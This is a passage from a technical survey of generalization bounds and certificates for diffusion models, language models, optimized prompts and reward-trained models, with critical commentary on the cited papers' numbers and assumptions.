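$$\text{gap}(\hat h)=\text{gap}(h^*)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{fresh}}\|\hat h-h^*\|^2+\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\|\hat h-h^*\|^2,$$

where the two expectations are over noised fresh data and noised training data. The gap of the true score averages zero over samples, because nobody chose it using the data. So the copying function's gap is, on average, the sum of two squared distances, and the last of them is the advantage that draws training towards it. Any valid bound has to be at least this large for a model that copies.

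### Novelty and fidelity

Working diffusion models generate new images, so something stops them from reaching the minimum loss. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, separate two properties that people often call by the same name. *Novelty* means that the samples are not copies of training data, and *fidelity* means that they have the quality and distribution of real data. A model that outputs pure noise has only novelty, and one that outputs its training set has only fidelity.

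They trained networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters on subsets of 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on 5,120 images. Their memorization score is the share of generated images that a copy-detection network finds to closely match a training image. They take memorization to begin at the training step where the test loss starts to diverge from the training loss.

The number of training steps before copying began grew in proportion to the number of training images. Larger networks began copying sooner but reached better fidelity first, as did networks trained with smaller batches or larger learning rates. Marion and Wu conclude that large models don't memorize mainly because their developers stop training long before copying begins, and they consider the question largely settled. Their experiments used at most 16,384 small images, and they say it is not entirely clear that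 every finding carries over to larger models and datasets.

The proportional delay fits the Langevin bound. With a constant step size and steady gradients, the KL divergence in that bound grows with the number of steps, so the limit on the gap depends on the number of steps divided by the number of data points. Marion and Wu used a different training method, so this agreement is only suggestive. But it favours bounds based on how far training has moved the weights over bounds based on the number of parameters, which cannot explain why larger networks had better fidelity.

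Farghly and colleagues look for what limits copying within the diffusion method itself. They measure how much the trained network changes when one training example is replaced, and use this sensitivity to bound the expected gap between training and true loss. Stopping the noising process slightly short of zero noise keeps the sensitivity low whatever the network's architecture. The randomness of stochastic gradient descent also keeps it low, and coarse time steps in the sampler have a similar effect on the generated images.

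### What a small gap can detect, and what it can't

In Marion and Wu's experiments, the onset of copying could be detected from the test loss, as the formula for the copying function's gap predicts. A certificate computed from the training data could in principle rule out wholesale copying without test images, by showing that the population loss is close to $C$, the lowest possible value. But nobody knows $C$ for photographs, just as nobody knows the entropy in the log-loss.

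The other common measures did not detect copying. Marion and Wu tracked two distances between generated and real images, the Fréchet inception distance and a sliced Wasserstein distance, both computed on features from an image-recognition network. For each measure, the distances to the training set and the test set stayed nearly equal, even as the model went from generating new images to copying. By the triangle inequality, these distances can differ by no more than the distance between the training set and the test set, which is small because both come from the same source. Under such a measure, a set of copies counts as a good sample from the real distribution.

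The loss also fails to reveal when a model copies only a few images, even though one copied image is enough for a privacy or copyright complaint. If a model memorizes 100 of its 1,000,000 training images, its empirical loss changes by at most $B/10{,}000$. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality for 1,000,000 data points is about twelve times larger, even for a model fixed in advance.

The larger omission is fidelity, because a small gap doesn't mean that the images are good. A network that always predicts zero noise generates only noise, but it has the same loss on every image, so its gap is zero on any sample, like that of the language model with the even split. Adding the empirical loss exposes this case, but the denoising loss also tracks visual quality poorly among good models. Marion and Wu note that classifier-free guidance, a common sampling technique, makes images look better but worsens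 the likelihood. Guidance changes how the sampler uses the network without changing the network's weights, so the denoising loss stays the same.

They also found a phase in the middle of training that they had not predicted, when the training loss was low but the generated images moved away from the real distribution before coming closer again. Overfitting does not explain this, because the distances to the training and test sets rose together. The cause is unknown, and the effect did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger image collection.

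Part of the mismatch comes from averaging over noise levels. The KL bound with $T\,\mathcal{E}(h)$ weights score errors equally at every level. *Tightening the Score Matching Gap for Diffusion Models* (Dupuis, Farghly et al., 2026) proves that this equal weighting can't be improved much in the worst case, but that errors at high noise matter less if the network or the data are regular enough. If the data satisfy a smoothness condition with the same constant as a standard normal distribution, an error at time $t$ has a weight proportional to $e^{-t}$ in the KL divergence from the model to the data. An error at $t=3$ then counts about a twentieth as much as one at $t=0$, because later denoising steps correct most of it.

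In a test on points around a circle, where one can estimate the KL divergence directly, the loss at low noise levels followed the divergence most closely during training. The usual training objective gives those levels the least weight. Two networks with the same bound on that objective can therefore produce images of quite different quality, depending on the noise levels where they make errors.

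## What do the bounds certify about language models?

Language models with billions of weights now have certificates well below the loss of random guessing, and most of these certificates come from one recipe. The developer smooths the predictions, which gives the log-loss a finite range $B$, and compresses the trained model into a file of $C$ bits. The length of the file then sets the model's prior probability in the weighted union bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every model that such a file can describe,

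$$L(h)\le\hat L(h)+B\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The small term $2\ln C$ accounts for marking where the file ends. The bound applies to a single set of weights, so it does not require running a randomly perturbed network.

### Whole documents as data points

The first certificates counted each document as one data point. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 million web pages with 9 billion tokens. A document's loss is its average log-loss per token.

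GPT-2 Small has 124 million weights, which take up 496 million bits when stored at 4 bits each. With 8 million data points and a loss range of 18.8 bits, the penalty is 87 bits per token, far above the 15.62-bit loss of random guessing. To bring the penalty down to 1 bit, the whole model would have to fit into about 65,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes.

Compressing a finished network that far ruins its performance, so Lotfi and colleagues restricted the training instead. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. They then made every entry of the thin matrices a random combination of the numbers in one short list. The starting weights and the random combinations are fixed in advance, so the file needs to contain only the list, with each number rounded to one of a few values.

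The best certificate for GPT-2 Small was 12.12 bits per token, for a compressed model whose validation loss was 10.53 bits. That model often wrote ungrammatical text. A GPT-2 Small trained without restrictions had a validation loss of 4.35 bits, but its certificate was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous.

Computing the training loss on the full training set would have taken eight GPUs three days, so Lotfi and colleagues evaluated 10,000 randomly chosen documents on one GPU in 45 minutes and added a Hoeffding term to the bound to account for sampling error. They also considered letting the loss range depend on the model, which would have avoided smoothing, but for a language model that range grows exponentially with the number of layers.

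Four larger models, with up to 849 million weights, had certificates between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. Lotfi and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models generalize better. The evidence is thin, because the whole spread is 0.17 bits and the certificates do not improve steadily with size. However, the team also tuned the larger models less. In a more convincing experiment, they shuffled the tokens within each training sequence. The certificates got worse, and the one for the error rate of the top prediction became vacuous, so the certificates do depend on the model having found structure in word order.

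### Azuma's inequality

OpenWebText has over a thousand times more tokens than documents, so a bound based on the number of tokens could allow a much longer compressed model file. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang et al., 2024) derives such a bound from Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent data.

Let $\ell_i$ be the loss of a fixed model on token $i$, and write $x_{<i}$ for all the text before it. Define

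$$D_i=\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\mid x_{<i}]-\ell_i,$$

where the expectation keeps the earlier text as it is and redraws only token $i$ from the true distribution of what could follow. The $D_i$ are not independent, but each has mean zero given everything before it. Probabilists call such a sequence a martingale difference sequence. Given the earlier text, $D_i$ also has a range of at most $B$, so Hoeffding's lemma applies to it:

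$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda D_i/n}\mid x_{<i}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2B^2/(8n^2)}.$$

Now take the expectation of $e^{\lambda(D_1+\cdots+D_n)/n}$ one token at a time, starting from the last. With all the earlier text held fixed, only the final factor is random, and its average is at most the constant on the right. The constant comes out of the expectation, which leaves the same problem with one token fewer. After $n$ rounds,

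$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_iD_i}\Big]\le e^{\lambda^2B^2/(8n)}.$$

This is exactly the limit for independent data, and the Chernoff method turns it into Azuma's inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\mid x_{<i}]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i\le B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The union bound over compressed models then works as before, with $n$ now the number of tokens.

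The much larger $n$ makes ordinary compression sufficient. Lotfi and colleagues took published models, rounded their weights to a few bits after training, and computed these certificates in bits per token:

| Model | Text | Certificate | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | OpenWebText | 8.50 | 15.62 |
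| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Amber, 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Amber | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Amber | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Meta's 2023 LLaMA2 models were stored at 2 bits per weight. With this compression and smoothing at α = 0.1, the penalty is about 1.2 bits for the smallest model and 3.6 bits for the largest, which is why the strongest predictor has the worst certificate. Nobody outside Meta knows whether Amber overlaps with LLaMA2's training data, but the certificates are valid either way, because the union bound covers every model with a short file, however it was trained.

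To check that the models' certificates reflect more than word frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for simple tables of word statistics. The best table, which predicts each token from the one before it, had a bound of 10.5 bits. Tables with longer contexts did worse because they take so many bits to store.

### Which average the token-level bound covers

Azuma's inequality bounds the expected loss on the next token, averaged over the contexts that occur in the training text, rather than the population loss. If the training text contains "the cat sat", the bound accounts for the fact that "ran" could have followed "the cat", but it does not cover what the model would predict after "the horse" if those words never appeared. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

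They argue that the average is still informative. Many words have synonyms, and almost anything can start a new sentence, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens by reciting the ones it saw. They also estimated the average for GPT-2 models of different sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to redraw the tokens, and found a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks. However, they compared only a few models from one family, in which the larger models are better at nearly everything.

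Because the certificate covers only training contexts, it can hold for a model that predicts badly on new documents. Suppose someone adds to GPT-2 Small a list of fingerprints, about 15 bits for each of the 8 million training documents. After the first 20 tokens of a document, the altered model checks the list and, if it finds no match, assigns equal probability to every token from then on. The list takes 120 million bits, which is only 0.013 bits per training token, and it raises the certificate by at most about 1.3 bits. The new certificate of roughly 9 bits is valid, since the model still predicts well in every training context, but the model's loss on nearly every new document is about 15.6 bits. A bound that treats documents as the data points rules out this construction, because 15 bits per data point gives a penalty of over 40 bits.

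No one trains models like this, and the example does not suggest that LLaMA2 fails on new text. But the evidence that it works on new text comes from testing it on new text, not from the certificate.

In some applications, the training contexts are the ones that matter. For example, biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and change a few positions. For a language model with 94 million weights, trained on antibody sequences, the certified upper bound on the loss was 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

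### A bound that uses the variance

Azuma's inequality allows for losses spread as widely as their range permits, but a good model's losses vary far less. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) replaces Azuma's inequality with one that uses the variation measured on the training text.

The proof compares each loss $\ell_i$ with a guess $m_i$ made before token $i$ appears. Finzi and colleagues use the loss that the model itself expects, which they compute from its own predicted probabilities. Let $A_i=(m_i-\ell_i)/B$, where $B$ is large enough to keep $A_i$ above −1, and fix a number $s$ between 0 and 1. Since $1+x\le e^x$,

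$$\mathbb{E}[1+sA_i\mid x_{<i}]\le\exp\!\Big(\frac sB\big(m_i-\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\mid x_{<i}]\big)\Big).$$

Dividing each factor $1+sA_i$ by the right-hand side and multiplying over all tokens gives a positive quantity with an expectation of at most 1. Markov's inequality limits it to $1/\delta$, and taking logarithms and rearranging gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\mid x_{<i}]-\ell_i\big)\le\frac{B\ln(1/\delta)}{sn}+\frac{B}{s}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i v(sA_i),\qquad v(x)=x-\ln(1+x).$$

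For small $x$, $v(x)$ is about $x^2/2$, so the last term is roughly proportional to the average squared difference between the actual and the expected loss. The developer can compute everything on the right from the training text and, by using a grid of values for $s$, can pick the best one afterwards.

For trained models the file length again joins $\ln(1/\delta)$. Let $c$ be the length of the file in nats per training token, plus a negligible confidence term. After smoothing and rounding the weights, the bound on the token-level average is

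$$\hat L(h)+c\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt c+\sqrt{2c}+\text{rounding loss},$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary size, $\Sigma$ measures the spread of the losses, and the rounding loss is the rise in training loss from storing the weights in fewer bits. The main penalty is now proportional to $c$ instead of $\sqrt c$, which helps whenever $c$ is small.

The size of $c$ depends on the ratio of weights to data. A model is *compute-optimal* if its developer divided a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data to get the lowest loss, which takes about 20 training tokens per weight. At that ratio, with 3 bits per weight, $c$ is about 0.10. In an illustration with these values and a vocabulary of 50,000, Finzi and colleagues estimate a total penalty of about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss would be about 2 nats, and random guessing would have a loss of about 11. Azuma's inequality would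 give a penalty of about 3 nats in the same setting, even without the rounding loss.

"Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale" computes the bound for the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 12 billion weights, trained on a text collection called the Pile. It stores the weights at 4 bits each and leaves out the largest model because the rounding failed. The bound on true loss improves with model size. But the two largest penalties, $c\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2c}$, together come to about 2.0 nats for a compute-optimal model of any size at 4 bits. The improvement comes from the lower training loss, $\Sigma$, and the rounding loss. The last two together contribute a fraction of a nat. The title is correct for the bound, but the part of the gap that provably shrinks is the smaller part.

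A stronger result would need $c$ to fall as models grow. Finzi and colleagues estimate how much information a model has absorbed by adding up how much the loss on each token fell between its first appearance in training and the end of the run. For Pythia this total grows roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so the information per token falls. At these sizes the estimate exceeds the simple count of bits, and it would fall below that count only at 20 to 30 billion weights. The estimate also does not certify a bound, because the argument subtracts the length of the shortest possible description of the training text given the model, and Finzi and colleagues can compute only an upper limit on that length, while a valid proof would need a lower limit.

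### Counting features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, count features and leave the weights uncompressed. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They freeze both networks, run calibration text to find which entries ever become active, and then allow only those entries. The bound includes a penalty for the choice of this pool.

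The certificate for GPT-2 Small was 14.84 bits per token with 200,000 calibration tokens (6,250 sequences of 32 tokens) and 70,000 test sequences, just below the 15.62 of random guessing. With 32,000 calibration tokens it was 20.11, because the smaller pool missed a feature in 33% of the test sequences and each miss counts as the largest possible loss. For Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, the certificates were 13.60 with the larger pool and 15.42 with the smaller one, against 17.97 for random guessing. Results from two models with two different autoencoders can't establish a trend, although Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal infer from them that larger models have sharper features.

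More than a third of GPT-2's 14.84 bits comes from overcounting the possible feature pools. The pool had 24,399 of the dictionary's 24,576 features, and the paper's counting formula is very loose when the pool is nearly the whole dictionary. This adds 7.0 bits to the certificate. Counting the possible sets of 177 omitted features instead would add only 1.4 bits, for a certificate of about 9.3. Even that term is unnecessary, because the pool came from separate calibration text and so was fixed before the test sequences were drawn. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound, which would be below 7.7 bits with their numbers. They prefer their own bound because it links the gap to the model's internal structure, but a term that the proof does not need explains little about why the gap is small.

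### Optimized prompts

A developer can also keep the model fixed and search for a good prompt. A natural prior over prompts is the probability that a language model would write each one. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) report in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* that Akinwande and colleagues introduced this idea in 2023 and, with thousands of examples, obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the test error on image classification.

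Madras and colleagues used 150 to 300 examples to compute bounds for prompts that ask Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether an online comment is hate speech. They improved the prior by first giving the language model a short description of the task, which makes relevant prompts more probable. They then searched automatically for the prompt with the lowest bound.

The winning prompt was "Is this hate speech?", which has a negative log-probability of 17.4 nats under this prior. Its training error was 0.131, its test error 0.112 and its certificate 0.468 at 90% confidence. With no task description, the best prompt had a negative log-probability of 44.5 nats and a certificate of 0.882. A search for accuracy alone found a much longer prompt with a lower training error (0.087), but its negative log-probability was 83 nats and its certificate was 1.63. Its test error was 0.141, slightly worse than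 the short prompt's, though the confidence intervals overlap.

An error bound of 0.468 on a yes-or-no question is barely better than the 0.5 error rate of a coin flip. The bound is loose partly because of the explicit formula used to compute it. The binary-KL bound would give about 0.37 for the winning prompt, even with only 160 examples. The proof also assumes that the frozen model is independent of the examples, but the comments come from a public dataset, so Gemini may have seen them in training.

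### Models trained on rewards

Much of the training after next-token prediction now uses *verifiable rewards*. The model writes an answer, a program checks it (by running unit tests, for instance), and reinforcement learning makes successful answers more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) derives certificates for such models.

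In this setting, a reward is 0 or 1, so its range is 1 and no smoothing is needed. But the proofs for next-token loss rely on the loss being a fixed function of the model and the data point, and here the model samples its answers at random, from a distribution that depends on the model.

Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the model with a device called the Gumbel-max trick. Suppose the model gives the possible next tokens probabilities $p_1,p_2,\dots$. For each token $v$, draw a random number $E_v$ from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and pick the token with the smallest $E_v/p_v$. Dividing by $p_v$ gives an exponential variable with rate $p_v$, and the smallest of several independent exponential variables is the $v$th with a probability proportional to its rate. So the procedure picks token $v$ with probability exactly $p_v$. (The usual version takes minus the logarithm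 of everything and picks the largest value, and $-\ln E_v$ is then called Gumbel noise.)

If a model gives "sat" 80% and "ran" 20%, and the draws are 1.5 for "sat" and 0.3 for "ran", dividing each draw by its word's probability gives 1.875 and 1.5. The next word is "ran" because it has the smaller ratio. A model with a 90/10 split would produce "sat" from the same draws. The noise has the same distribution for every model, and the entire answer is a fixed function of the prompt $x$, the noise $\xi$ and the model $h$.

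Let $R(h)$ be the expected reward on a new prompt, and $\hat R(h)$ the average over $n$ training prompts with $k$ sampled answers each. If the change from the original model to $h$ fits into a file of $C$ bits, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $h$ at once,

$$R(h)\ge\hat R(h)-B\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt k}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Higher rewards are better, so the certificate here is a lower limit. The proof splits the error into two parts. The first is the difference between the average reward on the $n$ prompts and on all prompts, with the reward averaged over all possible noise. The second is the difference, on the $n$ prompts, between that noise-averaged reward and the average reward of the $k$ answers sampled for each prompt. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality and the weighted union bound to each part with failure probability δ/2, using $n$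 data points for the first and $nk$ for the second.

For a file of 1,000 bits, 10,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the expression under the root is (693 + 14 + 4)/20,000 = 0.0355, and its square root is 0.19. With many answers per prompt, the margin is 0.19, so we can be 95% confident that a model that solves 70% of its training problems will solve at least 51% of new ones. With one answer per prompt, the margin doubles to 0.38.

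The doubling is unnecessary. The average reward of the $k$ answers to one prompt lies between 0 and 1 and has expected value $R(h)$, and these averages are independent across prompts. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies directly and gives the margin of 0.19 for any $k$, including $k = 1$.

### What the reward certificates show

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights. An ordinary adapter, the set of added weights that fine-tuning changes, was far too large to certify, so they trained in stages. They first used reinforcement learning to train a strong "teacher" with a normal LoRA adapter. They then trained a "student" with only 3,984 adjustable numbers to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on answers the student generated. Finally, they rounded each of the student's numbers to one of five levels and compressed the result.

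The files were between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte each. The table gives the margins the theorem implies for these files at δ = 0.05, with 64 answers per prompt. One is the 0.022 margin for estimating the average reward from 4,096 randomly chosen prompts.

| Task | Training prompts | File (bits) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.077 |
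| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.083 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.060 |

The reported gaps between the certificates and the student's accuracy were 6 to 11 percentage points. The certificates were 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The largest gain was in database queries, where the original model got only about 5% right. That task requires a strict answer format, so some of the gain may come from learning the format.

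The compression also reduced accuracy, with the student keeping 84% to 97% of the teacher's. In three of the four tasks, the steps from teacher to student lost another 6 to 11 points. Certificates were 15% lower on average when the small adapter learned directly from rewards instead of from the teacher.

A held-out test would give a better guarantee. Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for models evaluated on held-out prompts, and it has no term for the file length. It applies to the teacher as well as the student, and with 4,096 prompts, under 1% of the mathematics set, its margin is 0.024. The more interesting finding is that an edit of less than a kilobyte to a network with 4 billion weights was enough for most of the teacher's improvement. An edit that small cannot store the answers to half a million problems.

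That argument assumes the original model had not seen the problems. The file describes only the change from Qwen3.5-4B, and the proof treats Qwen3.5-4B as independent of the training prompts. Many of the prompts come from public datasets older than the model. If its pre-training included them, the student could do better on them than on new problems, and the theorem would not account for the difference.

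### The certified model and the deployed model

Most of these certificates cover a model that no one would deploy. The document-level certificate covers a GPT-2 model that writes ungrammatical text. The token-level certificates cover models with weights rounded to 2 to 4 bits, which is close to how people run language models, but with smoothed predictions. For the Pythia models at 4 bits, the smoothing in the proof replaces about one token in eight with a uniformly random one. In the sparse-feature experiments, it replaces one in two.

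A certificate for the compressed model does not apply to the original, because everything that compression removes could in principle be memorized text. Lotfi and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and some random, and then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The models lost the random sequences much sooner than the patterned ones. If large models behave the same way, compression tends to remove memorized text first, so the compressed model's certificate is a poor guide to the full model's gap. Bounding the difference between the two models' losses on new text would extend the certificate to the full model, but that requires held-out data, which could test the full model directly.

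The objection is weaker for prompts and rewards. An optimized prompt with its frozen model is exactly what the developer deploys. A developer who accepts the loss of accuracy can also deploy the reward-trained student with its certificate.

### Why a loss bound does not show how close the model is to the truth

The second objection applies even when the certified and deployed models are the same. The population log-loss is the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model, so a certified upper bound on the loss gives a useful upper bound on the divergence only if we also have a lower bound on the entropy.

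McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that data alone cannot provide a good one. They consider any method that takes $N$ independent samples, looks at how often items repeat, and reports a lower limit on the entropy that is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ whatever the distribution. For $N\ge50$ and any $k\ge2$, the reported limit is at most

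$$\ln(2kN^2)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta-1.01/k$, however large the real entropy is.

The proof uses a version of the birthday problem. From any distribution over a very large number of items, we can build a second one by keeping the $kN^2$ most likely items unchanged and spreading the remaining probability evenly over only $kN^2$ others. The new distribution has at most $2kN^2$ items, so its entropy is at most $\ln(2kN^2)$. Only repeats among the rare items can distinguish the two distributions, and in $N$ draws such a repeat has probability at most about $0.5/k$ under either. A method that is correct for the second distribution must therefore give a small value for the first as well.

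For 8 million documents and $k=100$, the limit is 37 nats, or 54 bits, per document. A document in OpenWebText has about 1,100 tokens, so any guaranteed lower bound on the entropy is at most 0.05 bits per token. GPT-2 Small's validation loss is 4.35 bits per token. We therefore can't rule out from the data that nearly all of that loss is KL divergence, which would put the model very far from the truth. Doubling the number of documents raises the limit by only 2 bits per document.

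The average entropy per token is no easier to estimate, because almost every long context occurs only once in the training text, and one observed continuation doesn't show whether others were possible. Finzi and colleagues divide the population loss into the entropy, the amount by which the training loss exceeds the entropy, and the generalization gap. Their theorem bounds only the gap. Researchers estimate the entropy by fitting a curve to the losses of many models and extrapolating to unlimited model size and data, but the estimate depends on the curve holding beyond the models they measured.

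Only upper limits on the entropy are easy to establish. Any model's log-loss is one, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that a modest sample is enough to estimate a bounded loss accurately. A lower limit would prove that no model could ever predict the text better than that. McAllester and Stratos remark that this would amount to proving that superintelligence cannot exist, so the lack of such a limit is unsurprising. A method that assumes something about English could report a higher lower limit, but that limit would be only as reliable as the assumption.

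When a developer compares two models on the same data, the entropy cancels, so the model with the lower population loss also has the lower KL divergence from the true distribution, by the same amount. Certificates alone can't show this difference, because they give only upper bounds, and showing that one model is worse requires a lower bound on its loss. A two-sided Hoeffding bound on a held-out test set gives both upper and lower bounds.

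## Why do the bounds loosen as data and models grow in dimension?

The PAC-Bayes bound often loosens in high dimension because the loss range $B$ often grows with the size of the data, and the KL divergence often grows with the size of the model. The number of pixels in an image and the number of weights in a network do not appear in the bound themselves. For generators trained on the Wasserstein distance, the certificate can be large even when the bound on the gap is small, because a finite sample in high dimension is far from the distribution it came from.

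### The range grows with the data

A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If each lies between 0 and 1, the diameter Δ is the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one, $\sqrt{12{,}288}\approx111$. The theorem for adversarial networks limits the gap to $\Delta\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$. With a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the bound is 35, or 25 with the tighter constant for the range term.

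Switching a tenth of an image's pixel values from 0 to 1 moves the image a distance of 35, which is also the size of the margin. If pixel values typically differ from mid-grey by 0.25, a generator that always outputs a plain grey square has a Wasserstein distance of about 28 from the real images. The margin is therefore larger than the whole loss of a generator that has learned nothing. Reducing the margin to 1 would take about 61 million images, and four times as many at 128 × 128 pixels.

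Part of this growth comes from the choice of units. Dividing every distance by the square root of the dimension, here $\sqrt{12{,}288}$, gives a diameter of 1 at any resolution, just as averaging the log-loss per token keeps its range fixed for long documents. But rescaling shrinks the true loss by the same factor as the margin, so the certificate is no more informative. The bound remains loose because Hoeffding's lemma uses only the diameter, which is the distance between an all-black and an all-white image, and photographs are much closer to one another than that. For losses that are plain averages over data points, variance-based bounds remove much of this looseness, provided that the KL divergence per example is small.

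### The KL term grows with the model

If the prior and the posterior both put normal noise of the same standard deviation on every weight, each weight that training moves by one standard deviation adds half a nat to the divergence. A million such weights add 500,000 nats. For $B=1$, the margin is then 2.2 with 50,000 data points, and it falls to 1 at 250,000 data points and to 0.1 at 25 million. To keep the divergence at 5,000 nats, the typical weight could move by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

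Widening the prior doesn't remove the KL penalty. If the prior's noise has ten times the standard deviation of the posterior's, even a weight that doesn't move adds $\ln 10-0.495\approx1.8$ nats, because the posterior specifies it ten times more precisely. A weight adds nothing only if the posterior leaves it as uncertain as the prior did. The penalty therefore depends on how many weights must be specified precisely, and compression and learned priors work by reducing that number.

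The distance that weights travel also depends on the amount of data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on different numbers of MNIST digits, one image at a time, until each network classified 99% of its training images correctly by a wide margin. The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, where $n$ is the number of training images. If the noise stays fixed, the KL divergence then grows like $n^{0.8}$ and the PAC-Bayes margin shrinks only like $n^{-0.1}$, or 7% for each doubling of the data, whereas the networks' test error fell by about 26% per doubling. Two published bounds based on the size of the weights grew like $n^{0.68}$, so ten times the data made them almost five times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

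The KL penalty can also be expressed in terms of how much probability the prior gives to good models. If the posterior is the prior restricted to models with low training error, the KL divergence is the logarithm of one over the prior probability of that set. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) calculates that certifying a 1.5% error rate with 60,000 data points requires a prior probability above $5.3\times10^{-12}$ for models with less than 1.65% training error. In the paper's comparison, a hypothetical prior that already sorts digits into 20 perfect clusters and labels the clusters at random gives the good models a probability of only $1.9\times10^{-20}$.

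The requirement is this strict because the Hoeffding form of the bound, the one with λ, doesn't tighten when the loss is small. For a 1.5% certificate, it allows a model with no training errors only about 24 nats of divergence, while the binary-KL form allows about 900. The imagined prior needs 45. The calculation is therefore a good argument against using the Hoeffding form for accurate classifiers, but a weak one against PAC-Bayes in general.

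### A sample can be far from its own distribution

Suppose that data are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional cube with side 1, and draw $n$ points. The region within a distance $r$ of some sample point has a volume of at most $n v_d r^d$, where $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If $r$ is small enough that this is one half, at least half of the probability mass must move at least $r$ to reach the sample. The Wasserstein distance between the sample and its distribution is then at least

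$$\frac r2=\frac12\Big(\frac{1}{2nv_d}\Big)^{1/d},$$

which shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. According to Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, Richard Dudley proved in 1968 that no distribution with a density does better than this rate, and that any bounded distribution in more than two dimensions achieves it.

| Dimension $d$ | $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ = 50,000 | Data needed to halve the distance |
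|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.027 | 8 times as much |
| 10 | 0.34 | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 0.90 | about 10³⁰ times |
| 12,288 | 0.999 | about 10³⁶⁹⁹ times |

Weed and Bach show that the convergence rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is lower for real images because they do not fill pixel space. If ten numbers are enough to describe every image in a collection, the relevant $d$ is 10, not 12,288. They also show that convergence can be much faster at small sample sizes. For example, data in eight tight clusters converge about as fast as data on eight points until the Wasserstein distance falls to about the width of a cluster.

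This matters for a trained generator because of a short argument in Schreuder, Brunel and Dalalyan (2020), in *Statistical guarantees for generative models without domination*. Let $P$ be the true distribution, $\hat P$ the sample, $\hat g$ the generator closest to the sample and $g^*$ the generator closest to $P$. Write $D$ for the distance. The triangle inequality and the choice of $\hat g$ give

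$$D(\hat g,P)\le D(\hat g,\hat P)+D(\hat P,P)\le D(g^*,\hat P)+D(\hat P,P)\le D(g^*,P)+2D(\hat P,P).$$

The trained generator is worse than the best available one by at most $2D(\hat P,P)$, twice the distance between the sample and the true distribution. Schreuder and colleagues suspect that this bound is pessimistic because it doesn't account for the structure of $P$. They assume that the data come from a smooth function of $d$ hidden numbers, apart from a little noise and a few outliers, and their rates depend on $d$ rather than on the number of pixels. They report that Biau and colleagues obtained the rate $n^{-1/2}$ when the critics are neural networks of a fixed architecture.

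The bounds on the gap by Mbacke and colleagues shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension, for a fixed KL divergence. This does not contradict the slow $n^{-1/d}$ rate, which applies to the average distance between a sample and its distribution. That distance can be large and still vary little from one sample to the next. By McDiarmid's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ it exceeds its average by at most $\Delta\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, whatever the dimension. With 50,000 points and δ = 0.05, that is 0.0055Δ.

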